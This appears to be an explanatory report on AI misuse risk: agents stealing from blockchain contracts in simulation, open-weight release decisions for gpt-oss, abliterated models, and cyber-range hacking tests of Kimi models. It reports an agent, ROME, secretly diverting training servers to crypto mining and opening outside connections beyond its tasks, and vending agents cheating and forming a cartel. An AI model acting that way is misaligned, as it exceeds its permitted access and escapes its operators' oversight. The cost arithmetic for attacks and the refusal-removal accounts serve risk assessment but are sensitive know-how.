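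In a project run by Anthropic and the MATS research programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues (2025) collected 405 contracts that real attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Ten models together robbed 207 of them, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. Because a model may have read about an old theft during training, the more informative test used only thefts that happened after each model's training data ended. In that test, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together took up to $4.6 million. Opus 4.5 alone succeeded on 13 of 20 contracts and took $3.7 million.

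These sums are a poor guide to what a thief could earn. The researchers already knew that every contract had a flaw, and two contracts accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million. The agents also started with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, far more than an ordinary criminal has.

So Xiao and colleagues ran a second test that comes closer to starting such a business. On 3 October 2025 they pointed Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 at copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found the same number of exploitable flaws, two, worth $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, which leaves

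$$\$3{,}694 - \$3{,}476 = \$218$$

or 5.9% of the takings. Per successful theft, the profit was $109.

In late 2025, an AI agent could therefore steal just about enough to cover its computing costs, not counting the researchers' time or the cost of laundering the proceeds. Luck also played a large part, since there were only two successes. The larger flaw was worth about $2,500, so an agent that found only that one would have lost nearly $1,000.

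The search would have lost money if two operators had run it on the same contracts at once and split the takings evenly. Each would have spent $3,476 to steal $1,847, a loss of $1,629. Four days after the agents found the smaller flaw, a real attacker independently used it to take about $1,000. Someone unconnected with the study rescued the money exposed by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. A thief who searched a little later would have paid for all the computing and found nothing.

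Xiao and colleagues found that the computing needed for a successful theft fell over four generations of Claude models, so that the same budget would buy about 3.4 times as many thefts. If the cost of the whole search fell in proportion, to about $1,020, three operators could each run it, split the $3,694 and make a small profit. The victims would lose no more than before, because all three agents would be going after the same two flaws.

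Poorer victims would become worth attacking, though. The researchers had excluded more than 20,000 contracts holding less than $1,000. With one flaw in roughly 1,400 contracts, an attempt on a contract holding $1,000 is worth about 70 cents on average, less than the $1.22 each attempt cost. At 36 cents an attempt, contracts holding down to about $500 would be worth trying, assuming that flaws are as common in small contracts and that the thief can take everything. The total stolen could then rise, as in the free-entry model.

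Later models are more capable. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past thefts, and the best agent, built on GPT-5.5, took $57.4 million in simulation at a cost of $2.39 a case. As in the first test by Xiao and colleagues, real thieves had already found those flaws, so the large apparent return does not show how profitable such agents would be. The more useful result is that the best agent scored 43.7% on exploiting flaws and only 23.4% on repairing them.

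Scores like these depend on how the test is run. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) repeated a similar benchmark and found that the agents' scores for detecting flaws were unstable and that a different model scored highest at exploiting them.

### Mining that nobody asked for

An agent has also turned to making money without being told to. A team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME to write software and do other computer tasks. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers do calculations in return for digital coins.

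The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an intruder. But the alerts kept recurring, and their times matched periods when the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent itself had diverted the team's processors to mining and opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, although none of its tasks called for either.

Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* describes this as an agent starting "a side hustle", which suggests more purpose than the evidence supports. The team doesn't say how much the mining earned or who would have received the money. It calls the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding it for completing tasks, but doesn't show why mining would have helped ROME complete any. The matching times make it hard to blame an outside intruder, but they don't establish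 that the agent was trying to make money.

Even so, the incident is a concern for operators who intend to stay within the law. ROME's developers ran the servers, kept detailed logs and had a commercial firewall, but they still needed an alarm to discover what their agent was doing. They responded by building training examples of safe behaviour. Someone running an agent on a rented server might not learn of such a problem until they received the bill or the police contacted them.

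Researchers have found in a laboratory that malicious software can run open-weight models on machines it has taken over, so whoever launches it doesn't have to pay for the computing.

### Real customers, banks and police

Agents that cheat simulated customers may still be easy for real ones to exploit. In December 2025 Anthropic and *The Wall Street Journal* put one agent in charge of a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices and made another its chief executive. The agents started with $1,000. Tangermann reports in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* that the purchases included a PlayStation 5 and several bottles of wine. The kiosk lost money, which OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) attributes to reporters who manipulated the agent.

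Andon Labs has since let agents called Luna and Mona manage real shops. According to Distill Intelligence, a site that tracks company announcements, Mona closed deals, hosted events and made 44,000 Swedish kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales, before costs. Mona lost money on one of the events in return for publicity. Anthropic judges that the gap between a "capable" business agent and a "completely robust" one "remains wide". That gap is less of a problem for a fraudster, who can tolerate frequent failures, than for a shopkeeper.

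In the vending simulations, agents also face no penalty for misconduct. In reality, a customer who is refused a refund can dispute the card payment, a bank that sees many disputes can close the seller's account, and price-fixing can lead to prosecution. Without these risks, the results can't show whether telling an agent to "keep me out of legal trouble" would make it more honest or only more careful.

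Some evidence suggests that telling agents the penalty for breaking a rule could backfire. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) used twelve models as purchasing agents bound by environmental rules. Stating the penalty could turn a legal duty into a calculation, which sometimes favoured breaking the rule. An operator who tells an agent what the fines are may unintentionally lead it to break the rules.

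The effect of supervision also varies by model. Anto and Vazquez, in *Oversight is Not Compliance*, had pairs of agents set prices under different kinds of oversight. A veto brought Claude Sonnet 4 down to the competitive price, while DeepSeek-Chat V3 responded best when asked to revise its price. GPT-5.4 mini kept its prices too high whatever the overseer did.

The agents may also have acted as they did because nothing was at stake. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that they knew they were in a simulation, and a person who bluffs at poker may still be honest at work. Andon Labs' co-founder doubts the comparison holds, because it is less clear that models can reliably tell a simulation from reality.

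Rivals are the hardest thing to simulate. Vending-Bench Arena usually has four agents in a market and *CoffeeBench* has six, but the fear of a flood of agents and the counterargument based on competition both concern markets with thousands of agents.

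## gpt-oss and the test of what users could turn it into

The vending and blockchain experiments tested models as their developers had released them. But anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a developer also needs to know what others could turn it into. OpenAI tried to find this out before August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019.

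gpt-oss comes in two sizes. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger runs on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller needs as little as 16 gigabytes. The test used the larger one.

Developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that this is of limited use once people can remove the refusals. The OpenAI researchers therefore modified gpt-oss as an attacker might. They trained it until it refused almost nothing, then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They assumed an attacker who has machine-learning experts and at least a million dollars for computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch.

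They then made two comparisons. The first was with a fixed threshold that OpenAI calls "High". In biology, a model reaches it if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The second was with existing models: the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High.

### How dangerous the altered versions were

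The table combines results from Wallace and colleagues with expert scores from the model card. The experts in the biology tests had doctorates and laboratory experience.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating biological threats | about 20% | above the experts | lower |
| Obscure practical knowledge, multiple choice | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' consensus | between the two | about one point apart |
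| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | below the experts | lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% for a strong expert | below the experts | lower |
| Professional hacking challenges | not measured | slightly better than before alteration | 3 points lower |
| Attacks on a cyber range (a simulated network) | not measured | 0% without hints | the same |

Sources disagree about which model did better on the test in the second row. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model. Wallace and colleagues put their altered version of gpt-oss one point above o3, while the model card puts o3 ahead. The two OpenAI documents used slightly different versions of gpt-oss, which may explain the disagreement. A gap of about one point is in effect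 a tie, and it does not describe biology as a whole, since Wallace and colleagues found o3 ahead on the other three biology tests in the table.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

Neither comparison is quite fair, and they are biased in opposite directions. The researchers did not give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so gpt-oss looks more dangerous relative to them than it was. But for biology, they used a version of o3 with its refusals removed to approximate what a determined user might get from the public version. If the public version's safeguards worked even moderately well, gpt-oss offered more to someone seeking to misuse it than this comparison suggests.

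The hacking results were less alarming. Extra training barely helped, and the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. That might be workable for someone searching for flaws in a private copy of a program, but probably not for an intruder on a live network, where hundreds of failed attempts would attract attention.

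OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the altered versions fell short of High, and the company published the weights. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that OpenAI measured itself against a shifting standard, under its own rules and without external oversight. The last criticism is a little harsh, since the evaluator METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method. OpenAI adopted 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they marked most urgent, but the reviewers had no say in the decision to publish the weights.

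### What has happened since

The results date from August 2025, and o3 is no longer a useful upper limit for what open-weight models can do. Zhang notes that DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, beat GPT-5, which OpenAI released after o3, on many reasoning tests. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. The same may well be true of the best open-weight models, which are now only months behind the closed ones.

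The score of zero on the cyber range is now the most outdated result. By May 2026 the strongest closed models were getting good at exploiting software flaws as well as finding them, and evaluators have since tested Kimi K3 and its successor for similar abilities.

Few developers have repeated this test. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported a similar test before release. The public therefore has less evidence about the worst case for most newer and stronger models than it had for gpt-oss.

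### Judging a release by what it adds

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, because it could not intervene after release. Most experts had come to favour judging openness by marginal risk, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "high-level consensus" in favour of this approach.

Under this rule, the verdict on a model depends partly on which models other developers have released. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found the altered version of gpt-oss generally ahead. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered version in biology. Their release therefore lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

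This argument is reasonable. If a criminal can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one deprives hospitals and researchers of it without hindering the criminal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases add up. Suppose developers test models for dangerous skills, and a score of 55 is enough to help a novice do serious harm. The best open-weight model scores 45, and the rule lets a developer publish any model that scores no more than five points above the best one available.

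| Release | Best score before | New score | Added by this release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 49 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 49 | 53 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 53 | 57 | 4 | 12 |

Every release passes, but the third crosses the dangerous level. If three companies made the releases, each can truthfully say that it added only four points. The harm may also rise unevenly, so the step from 53 to 57 does far more damage than the earlier steps.

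Measuring every release against the original 45 would stop the second model even though it is still below the dangerous level, while a fixed limit at 55 would stop only the third. Wallace and colleagues accept the need for something like a fixed limit. They recommend considering absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open-weight models to High without any single large jump.

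Defenders of release can answer that a limit on only one company achieves little. If one developer holds back and a rival publishes an equally capable model a month later, the limit has delayed access by only a month. What happened after the release of gpt-oss supports this argument. Within weeks, according to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations.

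This argument is strong for a developer whose model is about as capable as its competitors', but much weaker for the first developer to cross a dangerous threshold, because no equal model exists yet. It can also be self-fulfilling. If each of three developers publishes because the other two probably will, all three publish, though none might have done so alone. And a month's delay can be worthwhile if people use it to repair vulnerable software.

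A bigger problem for mass misuse is that two models with the same test score can differ greatly in what they cost to run. gpt-oss fits on one processor, while DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 are much larger. Wallace and colleagues treated test scores as the only measure of added risk, though they admit that how easy a model is to run or alter might matter too. It plainly matters for fraud. In the free-entry model above, cutting the price of computing to a tenth multiplied the victims' losses by ten, even though the agents' skill did not improve. A release could therefore increase crime considerably without raising the best available score.

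### Models that no longer refuse

OpenAI was right to assume that people would remove the refusals. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without them have appeared since its release. People make these "abliterated" models by editing the weights so that the model no longer refuses requests. In May 2026 an NPR report, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024. That figure counts uploaded models, many of them probably variants of the same few originals, so it does not show that the number of users grew tenfold.

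Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that the work once required a senior data scientist but that anybody with a $400 laptop could now do it. He must have meant small models, since a laptop at that price could not hold Kimi K3.

Evidence of what people do with these models is anecdotal. On one cybercrime forum, a user who wanted to make scam calls asked how to get around a model's safeguards, and another recommended a program that removes them. Security researchers and police also have legitimate uses for these models, such as simulating an attack they want to prevent. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the removal programs, compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask. He fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, their power will become permanent. His objection has some force when models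 refuse requests they should answer, but it does little to address the harm to scam victims.

Members of the US House of Representatives tried altered models on 22 April 2026. NCITE (2026), a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, ran the session with its students. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reports that the centre's researchers had asked two models to plan an attack on that summer's celebrations of America's 250th anniversary. The model with safeguards refused, and the abliterated model gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. In September 2026 NCITE reported a second demonstration on Capitol Hill.

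The April session clearly showed that refusals can disappear, but it gave much less information about marginal risk. To assess that risk, somebody would have to check whether the instructions would work and whether they were better than what a person could find with a search engine. The session also dealt largely with terrorism, so the members learned little about fraud.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) warns against mistaking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse for evidence of safety. That absence is surely some evidence about the models people have had so far, but it is poor evidence about a far more capable model whose weights have been edited to stop it refusing requests.

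### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Since users can switch off any filter around a model, researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a result in which filtering the data was ten times as effective against harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training. Casper and colleagues describe one filtering process that used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents.

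OpenAI filtered hazardous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, but the results were disappointing. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way, and the two did about equally well on biology. About half of the data in the reduced datasets remained, so the result may reflect mild filtering rather than a problem with filtering in general. Casper and colleagues suspect that how a developer filters matters a lot, but developers seldom publish enough detail to check this.

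Filtering has another weakness, which is a particular problem with agents. Researchers found that a model with no knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. An agent with a web browser can fetch such material itself.

Other researchers try to make a finished model resist further training, or to make it "unlearn" a subject. Developers often report that these defences survive thousands of steps of hostile training. Casper and colleagues write that even the best fail after several hundred steps when independent researchers attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even if a defence survived thousands of steps, an attacker might need only a few minutes and tens of dollars to break it.

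Newer ideas are further from use. Tse and colleagues mention work from July 2026 that puts selected abilities into separate modules during training, so that a developer can leave those modules out of the release. So far this has worked only at small scale. Encryption could in principle let people run a model only with the developer's cooperation, but Casper and colleagues put the practical limit of one such method at tens of millions of parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro is roughly 100,000 times larger. (A model that needs its developer's permission to run would also lose the independence for which many people choose open weights.)

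### An agent with ordinary skills

All of this works best when the dangerous knowledge forms a fairly distinct subject, as some of virology does. A money-making agent instead relies on general skills such as writing persuasive emails, negotiating, keeping accounts and fixing code. If a model couldn't write a convincing letter from a bank, a real bank couldn't use it to write to customers. Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to build durable safeguards when it covers a whole scientific field, but not when it targets a general tendency such as complying with harmful requests. It remains unclear whether filtering can separate offensive from defensive hacking, and separating fraud from salesmanship looks even harder.

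The hacking results for gpt-oss support the same conclusion. The altered model mostly failed because it managed time badly, used its tools poorly and gave up too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking. Early vending agents had much the same faults. Every developer is trying to fix them because paying customers want reliable agents, and the fixes will help fraudsters as much as shopkeepers. An attacker may therefore gain a great deal by waiting for the next general release and little from specialised training.

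That leaves trained refusals as the main obstacle inside the model. An operator can avoid them by finding an abliterated copy, but they may well stop the agent of someone who just types "make as much money as you can" into an ordinary download, and there could be many more people of that kind. Even this protection is fragile. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on harmless data accidentally weakened a model's safeguards, so a shop owner who trains an agent on old sales emails could unintentionally make it less scrupulous.

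OpenAI's test did not cover fraud, and it assumed the wrong kind of attacker for assessing mass misuse. Zhang argues that developers should specify attackers before they test, by technical skill, prior knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. OpenAI assumed an attacker with plenty of skill and money, but the typical operator in a wave of mass misuse would have little of either and would use a model that somebody else had altered. To test for that case, developers could train a version of the model to earn as much as possible by dishonest means in a simulated economy, subtract its running costs, and compare the result with what models already available for download can earn.

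### The framework of November 2026

The most detailed proposal for such decisions is the framework that Tse and colleagues published for Concordia AI and Z.AI in November 2026. It would require a worst-case test like OpenAI's before any frontier open-weight release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI staged the release of GLM-5.3, but do not say whether its safety evaluations included such a test.

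Tse and colleagues favor a stricter threshold than OpenAI, which held gpt-oss to the same High threshold as its hosted models. They argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability, because more people can alter it and nobody supervises its use. They would weigh the model's abilities, its likely users and where it might run against society's capacity to withstand the harm. They leave that weighing to overall judgment, so two careful developers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

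Each model is placed in one of three zones. A model is green, and its developer may publish it, if the risk is acceptable even after others have altered it. If a model is yellow, the developer should restrict its release, for example by giving access only to vetted researchers or by first offering it as a hosted service. A model is red if it has crossed a fixed limit, and the developer then suspends its release. If a model turns out to be red after publication, hosting platforms and the rest of society have to respond.

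Tse and colleagues still give marginal risk a large role. They would apply the heaviest scrutiny to models ahead of the closed frontier and only light measures to those well below it. That standard moves with the frontier, so a model well below it at the end of 2026 may be stronger than anything available when OpenAI tested gpt-oss. The fixed red limits partly address this problem. In the example of three releases, a red limit at 55 would stop the third model no matter how many equally capable models its rivals had published.

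But the red limits concern hacking, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control over AI. None covers ordinary fraud. The framework also leaves out systemic risks, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open weights make them worse than hosted models do. It would therefore probably miss a large number of small frauds, each too minor to cross a red limit. A developer could follow the framework conscientiously and still place a model that is very good at fraud in the green zone.

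## Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking ability in downloadable models

The framework's red limits do cover hacking, and government evaluators have directly measured the hacking ability of open-weight models. In July 2026, British and American evaluators found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models. In December, the British evaluators found that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was level with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

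### How a cyber range works

The simplest hacking tests are short exercises in which an agent must exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also uses longer tests. A real attack strings together dozens of steps across several machines, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, and short exercises test each skill only in isolation.

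A cyber range tests whether an agent can carry out an attack from start to finish. Evaluators build a simulated network and usually plant weaknesses in it, arranged so that exploiting one gives access to the next. They give the agent hacking tools and a starting point and tell it to reach the end. The attack counts as a full success only if the agent completes the last step. Otherwise, the evaluators record how far it got before it used up its token budget.

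AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and begins with the intruder already inside the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

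These averages can overstate how much of the attack an agent has completed. TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. An agent that reaches step 16 has therefore done less than half the work, though it may already have taken over machines that hold data worth stealing.

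### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The capability gap is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the gap in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure came from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6 from February 2026. The higher figure came from the ranges, where GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5 from November 2025. AISI gave the ranges less weight because it had few of them.

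Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July. A week later, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one part of the evaluation, models had to develop a working attack for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The most capable models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

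The test also gave partial credit. By that measure, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

K3 did better on The Last Ones, reaching step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company network by itself if someone directed it and gave it access to the network.

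Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports similar results from a separate test. It describes K3 as much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over a long attack, because K3 kept track of what it had done and recovered from failed approaches. On a harder set of challenges, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

K3 looked weak partly because closed models had improved so much that spring. With the same number of attempts and token limit, it completed 17 steps, slightly more than Opus 4.6 had in February and fewer than Mythos Preview had in April. K3 was therefore three to five months behind closed models on this range.

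### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026

By December, AISI had built harder ranges. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares the two models on three of them and calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, reports that AISI gave both models the same hacking tools, no internet connection and up to 200 million tokens per attempt, and that it ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards disabled and K3.1 Pro as released.

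The table adds The Last Ones for comparison.

| Range | What the agent faced | Open-weight model | Closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | starts inside a weakly defended network | Kimi K3: 1 of 10 | best two: 6 and 7 of 10 |
| Doing Life | starts inside; antivirus on every machine, weaker login methods disabled | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 3 of 10 | Mythos 5: 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced | starts outside with no passwords; one vulnerable website; patched machines, accounts with few privileges | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 1 of 10 | Mythos 5: none, though it came within two steps |
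| Zero Energy | stronger security, no planted route | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 0 of 12 | Mythos 5: 0 of 12 |

Newer closed models have since gone further. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models, with their hacking safeguards disabled, solved Zero Energy in every run they completed. They found routes AISI had not deliberately included. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

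K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, so AISI did not need to alter or trick it. An operator who wanted to use it for hacking wouldn't have to look for a copy modified to remove refusals. AISI used the model through an online service, though, and a host could still ban an ordinary customer for attacking a company.

### What a successful attack costs

Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42 to run, and that AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5. But an attacker also pays for the attempts that fail. If those cost the same, then on Doing Life

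$$\text{cost per success} = \frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}} = \frac{\$42}{0.3} = \$140$$

On Doing Life Advanced, where one attempt in ten succeeded, the cost per success would be $420. This figure and the one for the easier range are rough because each is based on only ten attempts. The three successes on the easier range are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the cost per success there could be between $65 and $630.

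The price of an attempt means little without the success rate. In July, AISI estimated that a full 100-million-token attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was the cheapest, but it made the least progress of the three on The Last Ones.

Real attacks would cost more because attackers must find a victim, often get into its network first, and turn the access into money. The range also always contains a route to the target, which a real network may not. If an operator made one attempt on each of 1,000 firms and one in a hundred succeeded, the computing would cost $42,000, or $4,200 per success. As with the ransomware prototype, costs this low could make small firms worth attacking.

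### Why the successor did better

For the headline results, evaluators compared K3 with the best closed models available in July, but K3.1 Pro, when its weights came out, was compared with a closed model already about four and a half months old. K3.1 Pro was also behind the best closed models of December, since it could not solve Zero Energy.

The newer model did improve, however. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which a developer trains a finished base model on tasks. Kimi's launch announcement describes reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot found that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with more post-training, and traced the rise to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier concludes that nobody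 deliberately trained the model to hack, but that reading is generous if some of the tasks were about security.

Moonshot removed security-related data at both stages before making the version it released. It then measured the effect on its own test, which uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model gets the source code and a hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

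| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (open-weight) | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Deccan Chronicle's *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) is accurate if the released model is compared with the version Moonshot held back. But the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3, which people could already download. The removal undid about a sixth of the improvement over K3, and its real effect may be even smaller. All four percentages are consistent with a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that small, the removal lowered the number of tasks solved by only two, which could be due to chance.

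Whether filtering can remove hacking ability from a model that is good at programming is an open question, but in this comparison it mostly could not. Moonshot kept the general coding tasks, and a model that can find and fix a subtle fault in a large program has much of what it needs to exploit one.

The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may also explain K3's weakness. Michael Kratsios, the American government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests. If Moonshot did train K3 largely on Claude's answers, those answers would have included plenty of programming but few working attacks, and K3 would have turned out strong in general but weak at hacking.

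This explanation fits both the July results and the later ones, since Moonshot's own reinforcement learning could have supplied what the copied answers lacked. But K3 would have shown the same pattern if Moonshot had done less training on security tasks, and neither AISI nor CAISI drew any conclusion about distillation. As support, The Decoder notes that evaluators had to disable the American models' safeguards to see their full ability. This shows that the ability is hard to copy through a public service, but it doesn't show that Moonshot tried to copy it. If the explanation is right, filters on closed models may slow the spread of hacking ability to open-weight models, though in this case the delay was only about three months.

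Part of the difference may come from the token limit, which was 100 million per attempt for K3 and 200 million for K3.1 Pro. AISI found in April that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached 100 million tokens. A token limit also constrains models more if they write at length. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model generated 150 million tokens in a standard set of tests, compared with a median of 87 million. K3 may have been similar, in which case the July evaluation made it look weaker than it was. AISI acknowledged that it probably underestimated open-weight models slightly because it had not tuned its set-up for them.

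AISI did not test K3.1 Pro on writing exploits for individual flaws, the task on which K3 had done worst. The only evidence that K3.1 Pro no longer has this weakness comes from Moonshot.

### What the ranges leave out

Three successes in ten attempts is not meaningfully different from two, so these tests are too small to show whether K3.1 Pro is noticeably better or worse than Mythos 5. But the gap between K3 and the leading models on the 41 V8 flaws, 0 versus 20, is much too large to be chance.

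The simulated networks had no security staff and no response to intrusions, and an agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Faisal adds that both versions of Doing Life contained a planted route and that none of the networks used cloud services. AISI therefore does not claim that K3.1 Pro could break into a well-defended organisation.

This makes the results a poor guide for a bank whose security team watches its network day and night. A firm with twelve employees and no security staff is much more like the range. If nobody notices failed attempts, an attacker can keep trying. An attacker who made up to five independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of success, would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once and would spend at most $210 at $42 per attempt.

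Real attackers also have options that the agents in the test did not. They can step in when an agent gets stuck, or switch from a difficult network to an easier one. Someone who only wants money has no reason to persist with a network like Zero Energy.

### How much warning the gap gives

These results can be interpreted as reassuring. Closed models reach a dangerous ability first, while their developers can still monitor users and block requests. The gap between closed and open-weight models then gives defenders some months to prepare before anyone can download a model with the same ability. AISI calls this "preparation time", and in December it found that the gap had "broadly held".

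The argument has some merit. After Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, it was clear that an open-weight model would eventually do the same, and Kimi K3 did in July. If closed models were not ahead, the first sign of a new ability might be an attack.

The length of the warning is less certain. AISI said in July that it could not predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps closed models had made that spring. K3.1 Pro then repeated them on schedule. The danger can also grow while the gap in months stays steady, because when closed models improve faster, each new open-weight model brings a larger increase in ability.

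Warnings about individual models can come too late. The joint evaluation of K3 appeared four days before the date Moonshot had set for publishing the weights. AISI's results for K3.1 Pro appeared on 8 December, nearly five weeks after the model became available to download. Moonshot had published its own score in October, but outsiders could not check it because only Moonshot could run the test.

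During the gap, someone with access to a strong closed model has to search important software for flaws. The software's maintainers have to confirm each flaw, write a patch and check that it doesn't break anything. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch. Large software companies can find and patch flaws quickly, and some of them can use the best models. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, so a small firm has to wait for others to find the flaws and fix them.

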